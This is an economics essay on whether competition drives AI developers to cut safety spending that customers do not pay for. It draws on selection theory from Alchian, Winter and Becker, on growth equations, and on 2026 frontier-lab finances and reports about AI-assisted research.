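# When competition punishes AI developers for costly safety, and when they can absorb the cost

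## What is the argument that markets weed out costly safety?

Market selection is the process by which more profitable firms survive and grow while others shrink, fail, or change owners or practices. Economists have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century to explain why firms in competitive markets tend to keep their costs down, even when few of their managers have worked out how. Some AI developers spend money on safety that their customers would not pay for. If the argument holds for them, competition will remove either those companies or that spending, whatever their leaders intend.

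Suppose two AI developers sell equally good models at the same price. Each takes in $100 million a year and has running costs of $90 million. The more careful developer spends a further $5 million a year on safety work that brings in no sales, so its profit is $5 million and its rival's is $10 million. The rival can spend the difference on computing power and release a better model next year, or it can cut its price by a tenth. If the careful developer matches the cut and sales stay the same, the rival breaks even and the careful developer loses $5 million. Savings or patient investors can cover that loss for a while, but it recurs every year.

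The 5% in this example needs careful interpretation, because much of what developers call safety pays for itself. Customers want a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private, so a developer that fixes such faults sells more. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has suggested that when we ask how competition affects safety, we should count only the part of safety that doesn't also help performance. Costly safety, in this sense, is safety work that lowers a developer's profit even after counting rewards from customers, insurers and courts. The cost gap is the lasting difference in cost, as a share of revenue, between a careful developer and an otherwise equal rival. A developer that spends 8% of revenue on safety and gets 3% back in extra sales and avoided lawsuits has a cost gap of 5%. Some gap usually remains, because many of the harms people fear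 from AI would fall on people who never bought the product.

### Alchian: selection without foresight

Armen Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms cannot know the best policy in advance, so economists should not explain what firms do by assuming that they know it. In textbook economics, a firm picks the action that yields the most profit. But under uncertainty each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average return than another but also a wider spread, neither can be said to "maximize profit."

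A firm's survival depends on the profit it actually makes, whatever its motives and however it made the profit. Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can still predict where the traffic will be. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver changes route. Alchian says the environment has "adopted" the survivors, though they may look as if they had adapted to it.

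Luck can therefore be mistaken for wisdom. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may owe its survival to the same kind of luck, and nobody can rule that out without knowing how many companies started and what risks they took.

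Alchian then brings purposeful behavior back into the analysis. Managers who cannot calculate the best policy imitate what seems to have worked for others, which produces conventional markups and "proper" advertising budgets. They also experiment, but they learn little from trial and error when conditions change too fast for them to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. Some innovate by accident when they copy badly. In Alchian's analogy to biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

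Alchian's example about wages comes closest to the case of safety. If wages rise, the average firm will end up using less labor relative to capital, even if every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. This is because firms that already used less labor have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The same could happen with safety spending. Every AI developer could truthfully report that it had kept its safety budget at the same share of revenue, and the industry's share could still fall because the developers that spent smaller shares on safety had grown and the others had not.

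Under this argument, a firm can survive without doing as well as possible. It only needs positive profits, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. The careful developer in the opening example is profitable until the price falls, and it would stay profitable if its rival wasted 5% of revenue on something else.

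### Friedman and Becker

Other economists soon strengthened the claim. According to Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization*, Stephen Enke, a colleague of Alchian's, argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible position survive in the long run. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profits because a business that behaves otherwise tends to lose resources and can last only if somebody adds more from outside.

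*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the 2017 introduction to a journal issue on these theories, calls Alchian's version much milder than Friedman's. The difference matters a great deal to a careful developer. On Friedman's version, any unrewarded 5% cost eventually drives the firm out of business, while on Alchian's it does so only if it makes the firm lose money against its actual rivals. Friedman's exception for outside resources is also large when companies depend on investors to fund their growth.

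Manne and Zywicki (2014) reverse this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, holding that if successful firms keep up a practice that looks wasteful, its persistence is evidence that it is efficient. By that reasoning, a safety budget that has survived competition must benefit the firm in some way. This seems too quick, because it assumes that competition has been strong enough, and has lasted long enough, to weed out inefficient practices. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that weaker strategies can last a long time if they gain a foothold early, so a costly practice may have survived because competition has not yet tested it.

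Gary Becker's 1957 theory of discrimination adds the case of an owner who knowingly keeps a practice that loses money. Some employers give up income to avoid hiring members of a particular group, and Becker, in the encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, measures the strength of their prejudice by how much they will forfeit. An owner who cares about AI safety has a better motive but is in the same financial position. The 5% this owner gives up is a fair measure of how much they care.

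*Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black 1999) summarizes Becker's argument that competition in the product market would drive out discrimination over the long run. Employers without a taste for discrimination can earn more and expand, or firms that discriminate can be taken over. Takeover could end costly safety work in the same way. If buyers pay ten times yearly profit, the careful developer is worth $50 million to an owner who keeps the safety work and $100 million to one who stops it. A founder with a controlling stake can turn down an offer from the second buyer, but shareholders who hold the stock for its return would probably accept it.

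Some evidence from Becker's own field suggests that takeovers have this effect. Fredrik Heyman, Helena Svaleryd and Jonas Vlachos found in 2013 that companies tend to employ a larger share of women after a buyout, according to IndustryWeek. The finding fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because new owners change staffing for many reasons. Becker also conceded that discrimination had persisted and at times flourished in competitive economies, although competition often weakened it. An owner who has enough money and refuses to sell can keep paying for a taste for a very long time.

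### What selection needs

Selection can act on a practice only if firms differ in it, each firm keeps its policy long enough for the results to add up, and growth depends on profit. AI developers meet the first condition, since they are mostly free to differ. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that most efforts to manage the risks of AI remain voluntary. The second condition is less secure. The report counts twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. A company that can rewrite its framework can drop an expensive clause long before the clause reduces its market share. The third condition fails to the extent that investors, rather than profits, fund growth.

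In 1952, Edith Penrose objected to the whole comparison with biology because firms, unlike genes, contain people who want things and make decisions. As Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she thought economists should give up any analogy that has no room for the search for profit, which is central to any account of what firms do. Penrose also complained that the comparison lends the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy.

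Penrose's more damaging point, which Tokumaru brings out, is that firms try to reduce uncertainty by changing the conditions around them that cause it. To predict which firms survive, an economist would have to foresee all these moves and the reactions to them, and Penrose thought nobody could. For instance, a careful AI developer might lobby for a law that imposes the same safety costs on its rivals, or persuade large customers to ask for the safety work it already does. Either would narrow the cost gap without the developer cutting its safety spending.

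*One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) records Alchian's 1953 reply that the theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added only because readers of a draft asked for it. The theory does seem independent of the analogy, since the examples of the travelers and the coin tossers don't depend on genes. But his reply does not answer Penrose's point that firms change their own conditions of survival. Penrose later grew friendlier to evolutionary thinking in economics.

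Sidney Winter accepted the idea of selection and asked when it would produce the result Friedman claimed. *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) supplied the explicit model that the earlier papers lacked. As Tokumaru describes it, every firm follows a fixed rule for setting its price and output. Profitable firms reinvest their profits and grow, loss-making firms shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The process stops when all the remaining firms break even. Some of them can have rules that are not the best, provided those rules do well enough at the prevailing price. Winter concluded that conditions must be very strict for only the best firms to survive.

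Winter distinguishes between a rule and the actions that follow from it. Competition acts on what firms do, so it does not affect a safety rule that no event has yet triggered. A developer's promise to halt training if a model shows some dangerous ability costs little until a model shows it, so until then rivals gain little advantage from having made no such promise. Competition first tests the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Yearly safety spending, by contrast, puts a developer at a disadvantage every year. In Winter's model, the careful developer with the 5% gap loses money at the price where its rival breaks even, and it shrinks.

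### Exit, shrinkage and conversion

Market selection against costly safety can end in exit, shrinkage or conversion. In exit, the careful developer runs out of money and closes. In shrinkage, it stays in business and keeps its safety policy, but loses market share until most people use other developers' models. In conversion, it survives by dropping the costly practice, either because its managers copy their rivals or because a new owner tells them to.

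All three outcomes fit Alchian's prediction, which concerned the make-up of the surviving population rather than the fate of any particular firm. They differ greatly for employees and investors. But for anybody who wants the safety work done, conversion is about as bad as exit, and it is much harder to notice because the company can keep its name, staff and mission statement. Conversion is probably also the most likely of the three where managers can change policy freely, since a developer can break up a safety team in an afternoon, while going bankrupt usually takes years. So competition might have removed most of the safety work from a market even if no careful developer has ever failed.

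### Rent, slack and the frontier in December 2026

Whether a 5% gap has these effects depends on how much rent the developer earns. Rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, and the firm can spend it on things the market does not demand. Suppose the same two developers have running costs of $60 million instead of $90 million, and each needs a profit of $10 million to keep its investors and replace its equipment. Each now has $30 million of rent, which is enough for the careful developer to pay for its safety work every year. Its rival still has $5 million more to put into growth, so the careful developer may fall behind, but it can stay in business.

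Slack is money, staff or time that a firm holds beyond what its current operations require. A developer that breaks even before paying for safety and has $50 million in the bank can fund safety work that costs $5 million a year for ten years. After that, it needs economic rent or new investors to continue the work.

How much rent developers have to spend depends partly on how close the competition is. It is close among frontier developers, the companies whose best models are among the most capable in the world. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

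## How fast does a small cost gap become lost market share?

Suppose the careful developer goes on spending 5% of its revenue on safety work that nobody pays for, and neither it nor its rival runs out of money. Its market share will shrink, but the argument so far gives no idea how quickly. Economists who model market selection often use the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In words, a firm's market share grows in proportion to its own profit margin minus the average margin in its market. In symbols:

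*ds/dt = a · s · (m − M)*

Here *s* is the firm's market share, *m* is its profit as a share of revenue, and *M* is the average margin in the market, with larger firms counting for more. The left side is how fast the share changes. The number *a* measures how strongly growth responds to margin. If *a* is 1, a firm whose margin is one percentage point above the average adds 1% to its share in a year, so a share of 20% becomes 20.2%.

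Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) replace margin with productivity in their version of the equation, in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, because they reason that more productive firms charge less and so win customers. They assume that more productive firms grow faster but leave open how much faster.

To compare two firms, write the equation once for each and subtract. The careful firm's share grows at the rate *a · (m₁ − M)* and its rival's at *a · (m₂ − M)*, so the market average drops out. What remains is the margin difference between the two, which is the cost gap *c*. The ratio of the careful firm's share to its rival's, or the odds between them, therefore falls at the steady rate *a · c*:

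*odds after t years = starting odds × exp(−a · c · t)*

Suppose two firms start with equal shares and a cost gap of 5%, so *c* is 0.05. If *a* is 1, the odds after five years are exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. The careful firm then sells about $78 worth for every $100 its rival sells, and it holds about 44% of the market. After 20 years it holds about 27%. If *a* is 5, its share falls to about 22% after five years.

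| Response of growth to margin (*a*) | Careful firm's share after 5 years | After 20 years | Years for the odds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49% | 45% | 69 |
| 1 | 44% | 27% | 14 |
| 5 | 22% | under 1% | 3 |

The same 5% cost gap does a developer little harm in the top row but is ruinous in the bottom row. Anyone who says that competition will punish costly safety is therefore making a claim about *a*, usually without giving a number.

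The equation describes market share, so a firm can lose share while its sales grow. In a market that grows by 30% a year, the careful firm with *a* equal to 1 would sell more than three times as much after five years, even as its share fell from 50% to 44%. The equation also can't represent bankruptcy, because a firm's share shrinks but never reaches zero. Finally, it holds *a* and *c* fixed, but the gap may widen if firms use revenue to build better models, and random shocks can have a much larger effect than a gap this small.

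### What makes growth respond to margin

The response is strong when firms pay for their growth out of profit, as they do in Winter's model. A firm that reinvests all its profit and needs $1 of new equipment for each extra $1 of yearly sales grows at a rate equal to its margin, so *a* is 1. If it needed only 20 cents of equipment, *a* would be 5. If it needed $2 and paid half its profit to its owners, *a* would be 0.25.

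Outside money weakens this link. When investors will fund either developer, the careful one can buy as much computing power as its rival despite its lower margin, and *a* falls toward zero while the funding lasts. If investors start considering margins when they decide whom to fund, *a* rises again.

A rival can also use its advantage to cut prices, and then *a* depends on how readily customers switch. A value of 5 means that a 5% price difference lowers the odds by about 22% a year. That value seems plausible for buyers who compare offers often and can switch easily, but much too high for buyers with long contracts or software built around one supplier's product. AI developers have customers of both kinds. A programmer may be able to switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, while a hospital that has spent a year testing one model would have to start the tests again.

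The two channels don't simply add up, because the rival can't spend the same dollar on both equipment and a price cut.

### How strong selection is in practice

Inefficient producers are common, which they would not be if *a* were large in most industries. In *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the research, Syverson (2010) reports that within a narrow American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the average ratio is above five to one. Syverson (2012), *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw blade manufacturing as an example of a narrow industry.

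A 5% gap looks small next to these differences. If the better of the two American plants spends 50 cents for each dollar of sales, the worse one spends 96 cents, so its margin is 46 points lower. With *a* equal to 1, the worse plant's market share relative to the better plant's would halve every 18 months. Either *a* is well below 1 or new weak plants keep replacing the old ones, and probably both are true.

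In the estimates that Syverson collects, 60% to 80% of a plant's productivity lead or lag carries over from one year to the next, so at most a third of a typical lag remains after five years. A safety budget that managers renew every year would last longer, which would give selection more time to work. Syverson also reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied.

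The effect of a cost gap is hard to measure partly because most data sets record what a plant earned, not how many units it made, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* by studying industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities. Plants that made more units from the same inputs tended to charge less, which hid some of their advantage in the revenue figures. Strong demand for a plant's product also helped it survive. Earlier studies had mixed the effects of efficiency and demand, and so understated both.

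Market selection therefore favors profitable firms, and efficiency is only one source of profit. A developer with higher costs can outlast a more efficient one if customers prefer its product for some other reason, though it would still do better without the extra cost.

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2009) looked at profit directly in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*. They followed Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees, and compared firms within the same industry. More productive firms had higher margins, as the theory requires. But firms with higher margins did not visibly grow faster. When the researchers plotted sales growth against margin, a flat line fitted the points well, and the plot of growth against productivity looked much the same.

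If *a* had been 1, firms with margins 20 points higher would have grown 20 points faster, and this would have been visible in the plots. Margins also persisted almost entirely from one year to the next (the average coefficient was 0.94 in Italy and 0.97 in France), but growth rates mostly did not (0.19 and 0.17), so consistently profitable firms evidently did not consistently outgrow their competitors.

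Some firms have low margins because they are cutting prices to grow. These firms make the line flatter even if a cost advantage does help a firm expand, which is a reason to discount the flat line somewhat.

The researchers then allowed for each firm's own constant tendency to grow fast or slowly. Productivity now had a small positive effect on growth in practically every industry. They put its contribution to the variation in growth rates at typically below 5%. However, the ratio they define seems to measure a share of all the variation rather than of the part their equation explains, and on that reading the average is about 12%, which is still minor. Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that firms have much "behavioural freedom" in what they do with an advantage. For example, the owners of an efficient family firm may not want it to be bigger.

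This correction sets aside the constant features of each firm. A lasting cost gap, such as one caused by costly safety, is one of those features, so the correction will miss most of its effect. Dosi and colleagues therefore studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007 with a method that keeps each firm's average productivity in the analysis. The link between productivity and growth was still weak in all four countries, though selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones.

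They also found that a firm's growth responded more to changes in its relative productivity than to the level. If AI developers are similar, one that has always had a 5% cost disadvantage would lose less market share than one that has just acquired it.

This suggests that *a* is well below 1 for the typical manufacturer, closer to the top row of the table than the bottom. There are two reasons not to apply that value directly to AI. First, it is an average over thousands of firms, many of which sell to customers who have little reason to switch. Second, it comes from firms that stayed in the data. Dosi and colleagues could not tell a firm that had closed from one whose records were missing, so their results largely exclude the most severe form of selection.

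### Exit and conversion among Austrian start-ups

In Becker's theory of discrimination, the owner gives up profit on purpose, which makes it a closer parallel to costly safety than ordinary inefficiency is. Weber and Zulehner (2009) tested the theory in *Competition and Gender Prejudice* by looking at how long start-ups survived, using Austrian records that link employers to their employees over time. They could not observe prejudice itself, so they took a low share of female employees, relative to the industry average, as a sign of it.

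Start-ups with the lowest shares of women closed about 18 months earlier than those with a median share, while those with the highest shares lasted about as long as the median ones. The highly discriminatory start-ups that survived hired more women over time.

This is good evidence that exit and conversion can happen at the same time. The replicator equation would leave out the conversions because it holds each firm's policy fixed.

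Weber and Zulehner's study is weaker evidence about speed. A founder who hires almost no women may be a poor judge of people in general, so some of the 18 months may reflect bad hiring rather than prejudice. Weber and Zulehner also didn't directly measure how much profit the prejudice cost, so nobody can turn the 18 months into a value of *a*. Start-ups tend to have little slack, which probably speeds up both exit and conversion.

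### When maximizing payouts is fatal

Everything so far assumes that higher profit helps a firm survive. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) built a model in which firms that maximize profit are certain to fail, while some other firms survive forever.

Each firm's earnings in the model vary randomly around an average. The earnings go into a reserve, from which the entrepreneur can pay investors and himself. The firm goes bankrupt when the reserve is empty. Dutta and Radner use "profit" to mean these payouts, with later ones counting for less because of interest.

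An entrepreneur who wants the largest expected payouts should let the firm's reserve build up to a certain level and immediately pay out anything above it. An extra dollar in the reserve helps protect the firm against a run of losses, but it adds less protection the more the firm already has, and past some point it is worth more to the owner as a payout. Because the reserve never rises above that level, a long enough run of losses is certain to empty it eventually and cause the firm to fail. The expected time until that happens is finite.

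Now take a firm that pays out a fixed amount each year, less than it earns on average. Its reserve tends to grow, and it may grow out of danger. Its chance of never going bankrupt is

*1 − exp(−2 · (e − w) · y / v)*

where *e* is average yearly earnings, *w* is the yearly payout, *y* is the starting reserve and *v* is the variance of yearly earnings. A firm with $50 million in reserve might earn $10 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If it pays out $5 million a year, it has a 71% chance of surviving forever.

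The formula gives the same result whether the $5 million goes to shareholders or to safety researchers. A developer that spends it on safety, pays no dividends and saves the rest has the same 71% chance. But a rival that skips the safety work and saves that money as well has a 92% chance, and a developer whose safety budget takes up all its average earnings will certainly fail. In this model, saving improves a developer's odds, so costly safety survives only when the developer's owners are thrifty about other things.

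A firm that is certain to fail can also take more than a century to do so, which is little help to a careful AI developer competing with it. With the same earnings and an interest rate of 5%, the firm that maximizes payouts would hold up to about $84 million in reserve. Starting with that reserve, it would last about 120 years on average, according to the formulas in Dutta and Radner's proof. If its earnings swung twice as widely, it would last about 26 years.

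Dutta and Radner argue that entrepreneurs who don't maximize profit can still attract investors, because a firm able to earn more than the going rate of return can offer investors that rate and use the surplus as it likes. The surplus is rent, so entrepreneurs in the model have this freedom only where there is rent. Rent requires that firms differ in productivity or that they have no start-up costs they can't recover. Friedman would be right if anybody could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because only entrepreneurs who maximized profit would then get funding.

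The result also assumes that no firm can earn money without risk, that there are no takeovers, and that returns to capital diminish. With constant or increasing returns, the highest possible profit in the model would be either zero or infinite. Firms close when their reserves run out, although Dutta and Radner argue that the conclusion would hold if firms could raise more money at a rising cost. The model also leaves out competition for customers, so no rival can cut its price as the one in the opening example did. Dutta and Radner had only preliminary results on that kind of competition, which suggested that profit maximizers would not be certain either to survive or to fail.

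Their definition of profit as payouts matters most for AI. A rival that puts its extra 5% into computing power is not maximizing payouts, at least not yet, so the theorem doesn't predict that it will fail. They accept that if profit meant earnings, as in the evolutionary models of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, fully rational profit maximizers would win in the end.

The theorem is also about the number of firms, regardless of their size. Dutta and Radner mention a related model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms do compete for customers. In that model, firms that aim only to survive eventually make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

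## Can increasing returns make a small cost gap decisive?

The replicator equation holds the cost gap fixed, so a 5% gap does the same proportional harm every year. This may understate the harm in AI. A developer that earns more can buy more computing power and train a better model, which should bring in still more money. A small disadvantage this year would then cause a larger one next year. Economists call this increasing returns.

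### Arthur's model of lock-in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1989) modeled buyers who choose one after another between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Some buyers start out preferring technology A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

Suppose the two kinds of buyers are equally common and arrive in random order. Each buyer values their favorite 10 points above the alternative, and every earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. The first buyers all take their favorites, so the lead shifts back and forth at random. But once A is 11 buyers ahead, its lead outweighs the tastes of people who prefer B, and everyone buys A from then on. On average, it takes 121 buyers for one technology to get this far ahead, and each is equally likely to do so.

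If adoption did not improve the technologies, chance differences among early adopters would average out and each technology would get about half of the market. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, points out that under increasing returns, small events don't always average out and can settle market shares permanently. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. IIASA, the research institute that published the working paper, adds the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, though economists have argued ever since about whether the losing products were better.

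Arthur concludes that a market can lock into the worse technology, that nobody can predict the winner from the usual facts about supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the result. In the example, if A is 50 buyers ahead, a five-point subsidy to B doesn't change any buyer's choice. Expectations can make this worse, because a buyer who thinks A will win has a reason to choose it before it leads.

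In this model one developer takes the whole market, but when the cost gap is small, which one wins depends far more on luck than on cost. Suppose that safety spending makes A slightly more expensive, so that every buyer values it half a point less. B now needs a lead of only 10 to win over A's natural customers, while A still needs 11 to win over B's. A's chance of taking the whole market falls from 50% to about 48%. If buyers valued A five points less, its chance would fall to about 27%.

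The model doesn't fit AI closely. Nobody in it owns the technologies, so nobody can cut a price to get ahead. And a chatbot, unlike a railway gauge, doesn't become much more valuable to each user as more people use it. If AI has increasing returns, they probably come mostly through money.

### From revenue to computing power and back

In the loop proposed for AI, revenue buys computing power, computing power makes models more capable, and more capable models bring in more revenue. AI developers' finances give some support to each link.

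Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI writer's close reading of the company's prospectus. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it could not have signed contracts on that scale without expecting far more revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the same prospectus, notes that the company's revenue now exceeds what it pays for computing power.

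The link from capability back to revenue also seems strong. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in that quarter. Mowshowitz partly attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with other companies' models, although he also mentions data retention problems with one model and claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right about quality, customers responded to it within months.

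Outside money weakens the first link. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so for now its revenue does not limit how much computing power it can buy. Google's revenue does not limit its purchases either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout.

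A simple equation shows what the loop does to a careful developer:

*x′ = r · (1 − τ) · x^β*

Here *x* is the developer's size, which we can take to be its yearly revenue, and *x′* is how much that revenue grows in a year. *r* sets the general pace of growth, and *τ* is the share of reinvestment that the developer spends on safety. The exponent *β* measures how strongly growth depends on size. If a developer doubles in size, the revenue it adds each year rises by 41% when *β* is 0.5, by 100% when *β* is 1, and by 183% when *β* is 1.5.

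The safety share *τ* is a share of the developer's budget, while the cost gap is a share of revenue. A developer that reinvests half its revenue and spends 5% of revenue on safety has a *τ* of 10%. If investors then quadruple its budget and its safety spending stays the same, *τ* falls to 2.5%.

Take two developers that start at the same size, one with a *τ* of 5% and the other with none. When *β* is below 1, the careful developer falls behind for a while and then settles at a fixed fraction of its rival's size:

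*final ratio = (1 − τ)^(1/(1 − β))*

When *β* is 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the careful developer ends up 90% as large as its rival. When *β* is 0.9, the exponent is 10 and the careful developer ends up 60% as large. Head starts fade in this case, so the final ratio is the same even if one developer begins well behind.

When *β* is exactly 1, both developers grow exponentially, and the ratio of the careful developer's size to its rival's is *exp(−r · τ · t)*, which falls toward zero. This is the same steady decay as in the replicator equation, with *r · τ* in place of *a · c*, and it is faster when the industry grows faster. In an industry that grows by 35% a year, the careful developer would take 46 years to fall to half its rival's size. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of 45% every three months, it would take about nine years.

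When *β* is above 1, growth speeds up as a developer gets bigger, and in the equation the rival reaches infinite size at a definite date. With *β* of 1.5, the careful developer is only about 400 times its starting size on that date. In practice, chips, electricity or customers would run out first and bring *β* back down, but the leader could get very far ahead before that happened.

The ratio depends on how much the rival has grown, and not on how long the growth took. That makes the cases easy to compare:

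| *β* | Careful developer's size relative to its rival, once the rival has grown 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 83% | 78% | 60% |
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 71% | falls toward zero |
| 1.5 | 81% | 48% | 16% | falls toward zero |

The last column matters less than it seems to. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a full year, is about $67 billion. If that grew a thousandfold, it would be more than half of what the world economy now produces in a year. When *β* is 1, the careful developer falls to half its rival's size only after the rival has grown about a millionfold, and the world economy has no room for that. After thousandfold growth, which is about the most possible, the careful developer would be 78% of its rival's size if *β* is 0.9 and 71% if it is 1, a much smaller difference than the one between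 survival and ruin that the table seems to show.

A small safety share matters much more when *β* is well above 1. At 1.5, a careful developer with a 5% safety share loses more than half its relative size by the time its rival has grown a hundredfold. Anyone who argues that increasing returns will make costly safety fatal therefore needs to estimate *β* and show that it stays clearly above 1 over a long stretch of growth.

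Even then, the careful developer doesn't necessarily lose. With *β* of 1.5, it wins if it starts 11% larger than its rival, because its head start outweighs its safety spending. Increasing returns make any small disadvantage matter more, and safety spending is only one possible source; a botched training run could easily set a developer back more.

### When models help to build their successors

Spending more on computing power probably brings diminishing returns by itself. But AI that does AI research could raise *β* above 1, because a developer with better models would also do its research faster.

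*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models these two effects separately. It follows AI labs from when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering to when one surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab's pace of progress is its research productivity multiplied by the square root of the computing power it devotes to research, so quadrupling that computing power only doubles the pace. But productivity rises as AI models improve, and by the end of the period the same computing power yields ten times as much progress as at the start.

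Gan's square root gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to help with research for *β* to reach 1. Suppose each step of progress adds the same amount of revenue, and a developer that doubles its revenue also doubles its research computing power. The extra computing power speeds up progress by 41%. If nothing else speeds it up, *β* is 0.5. If the better models that came with the growth also make research 41% more productive, the two effects multiply to double the pace, and *β* is 1. If the models help more than that, *β* is above 1.

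The square root also reduces how much safety slows a developer, since one with 5% less computing power for research would progress only about 2.5% more slowly. But Gan assumes this exponent rather than estimating it.

In Gan's baseline, a lab puts half its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety, with the rest going to customers, and the whole period lasts 18 months. By Gan's equations, a rival that moves the 5% from safety into research finishes about 16 days sooner. A lab that halves its research share, a far larger sacrifice, finishes in 22.1 months, about four months later than the baseline.

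Even short delays can leave a lab well behind, because progress in the model accelerates so much that the second half of Gan's capability scale takes only the last three months. When the rival that dropped its safety work finishes, the careful lab is about 85% of the way along the scale. When a full-speed lab finishes, the one that halved its research is only 44% of the way. A 16-day delay could be decisive if the first lab to finish can use that time to win customers or build a successor that rivals can't match, but it matters little if that lab merely has the best product for two weeks.

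In Gan's model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months regardless of its revenue. If labs with more revenue could buy more computing power, the lead would be larger. But Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, and the tenfold rise in productivity is an assumption about AI that is better than today's.

### What developers report about the speed-up

Frontier developers disagree about how far this has gone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as saying that the company's business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its models improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Prospectuses are a poor guide to likelihood, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk and commercial reasons to describe an exciting plan. Still, Anthropic would be unlikely to build its strategy around research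 automation if it believed the advantage was only modest.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in an interview published on November 29, 2026, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to November 18. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power Google uses to develop the next Gemini models.

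A month earlier, however, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was more cautious, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. The News International, citing the same report, writes that AI produces more than 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

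These figures can be reconciled. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI cuts that to zero, the project goes about 1.4 times as fast, and further improvements in coding can't speed it up. The remaining 70% includes waiting for experiments to run and deciding which ones to try. So AI could help in every project at Google without changing the lab's overall pace very much. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview.

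The formal report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it directly addressed overall speed. But a developer has a reason to understate acceleration in a safety report, where a fast pace counts as a danger, and its chief has a reason to exaggerate it in public.

We can't infer *β* from either statement, because a speed-up can raise *r* without changing *β*. If AI doubles the pace of research at every developer, the careful developer falls behind sooner but is no further behind after the same amount of growth. *β* rises only if the developers that are ahead get more help from AI than those behind them. It isn't obvious that they do while companies sell their best models to the public, since a smaller developer's programmers can use them too. The leader's private advantage comes from models it has built but not released.

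The growth figures are a rough check on whether *β* is above 1, because a developer's growth rate should then rise as it gets bigger. Anthropic's growth rate fell in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is very little evidence, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth. A long run of rising growth rates at the leading company would be good evidence for a strong loop.

### Copying, staff moves and customers who use several models

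The reinvestment equation assumes that each developer learns only from its own research, but developers also learn from one another. In distillation, a follower can put thousands of questions to the leader's stronger model and train its own model to give similar answers. The follower gains some of the leader's abilities without paying for the experiments behind them. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge of which methods work and which failed.

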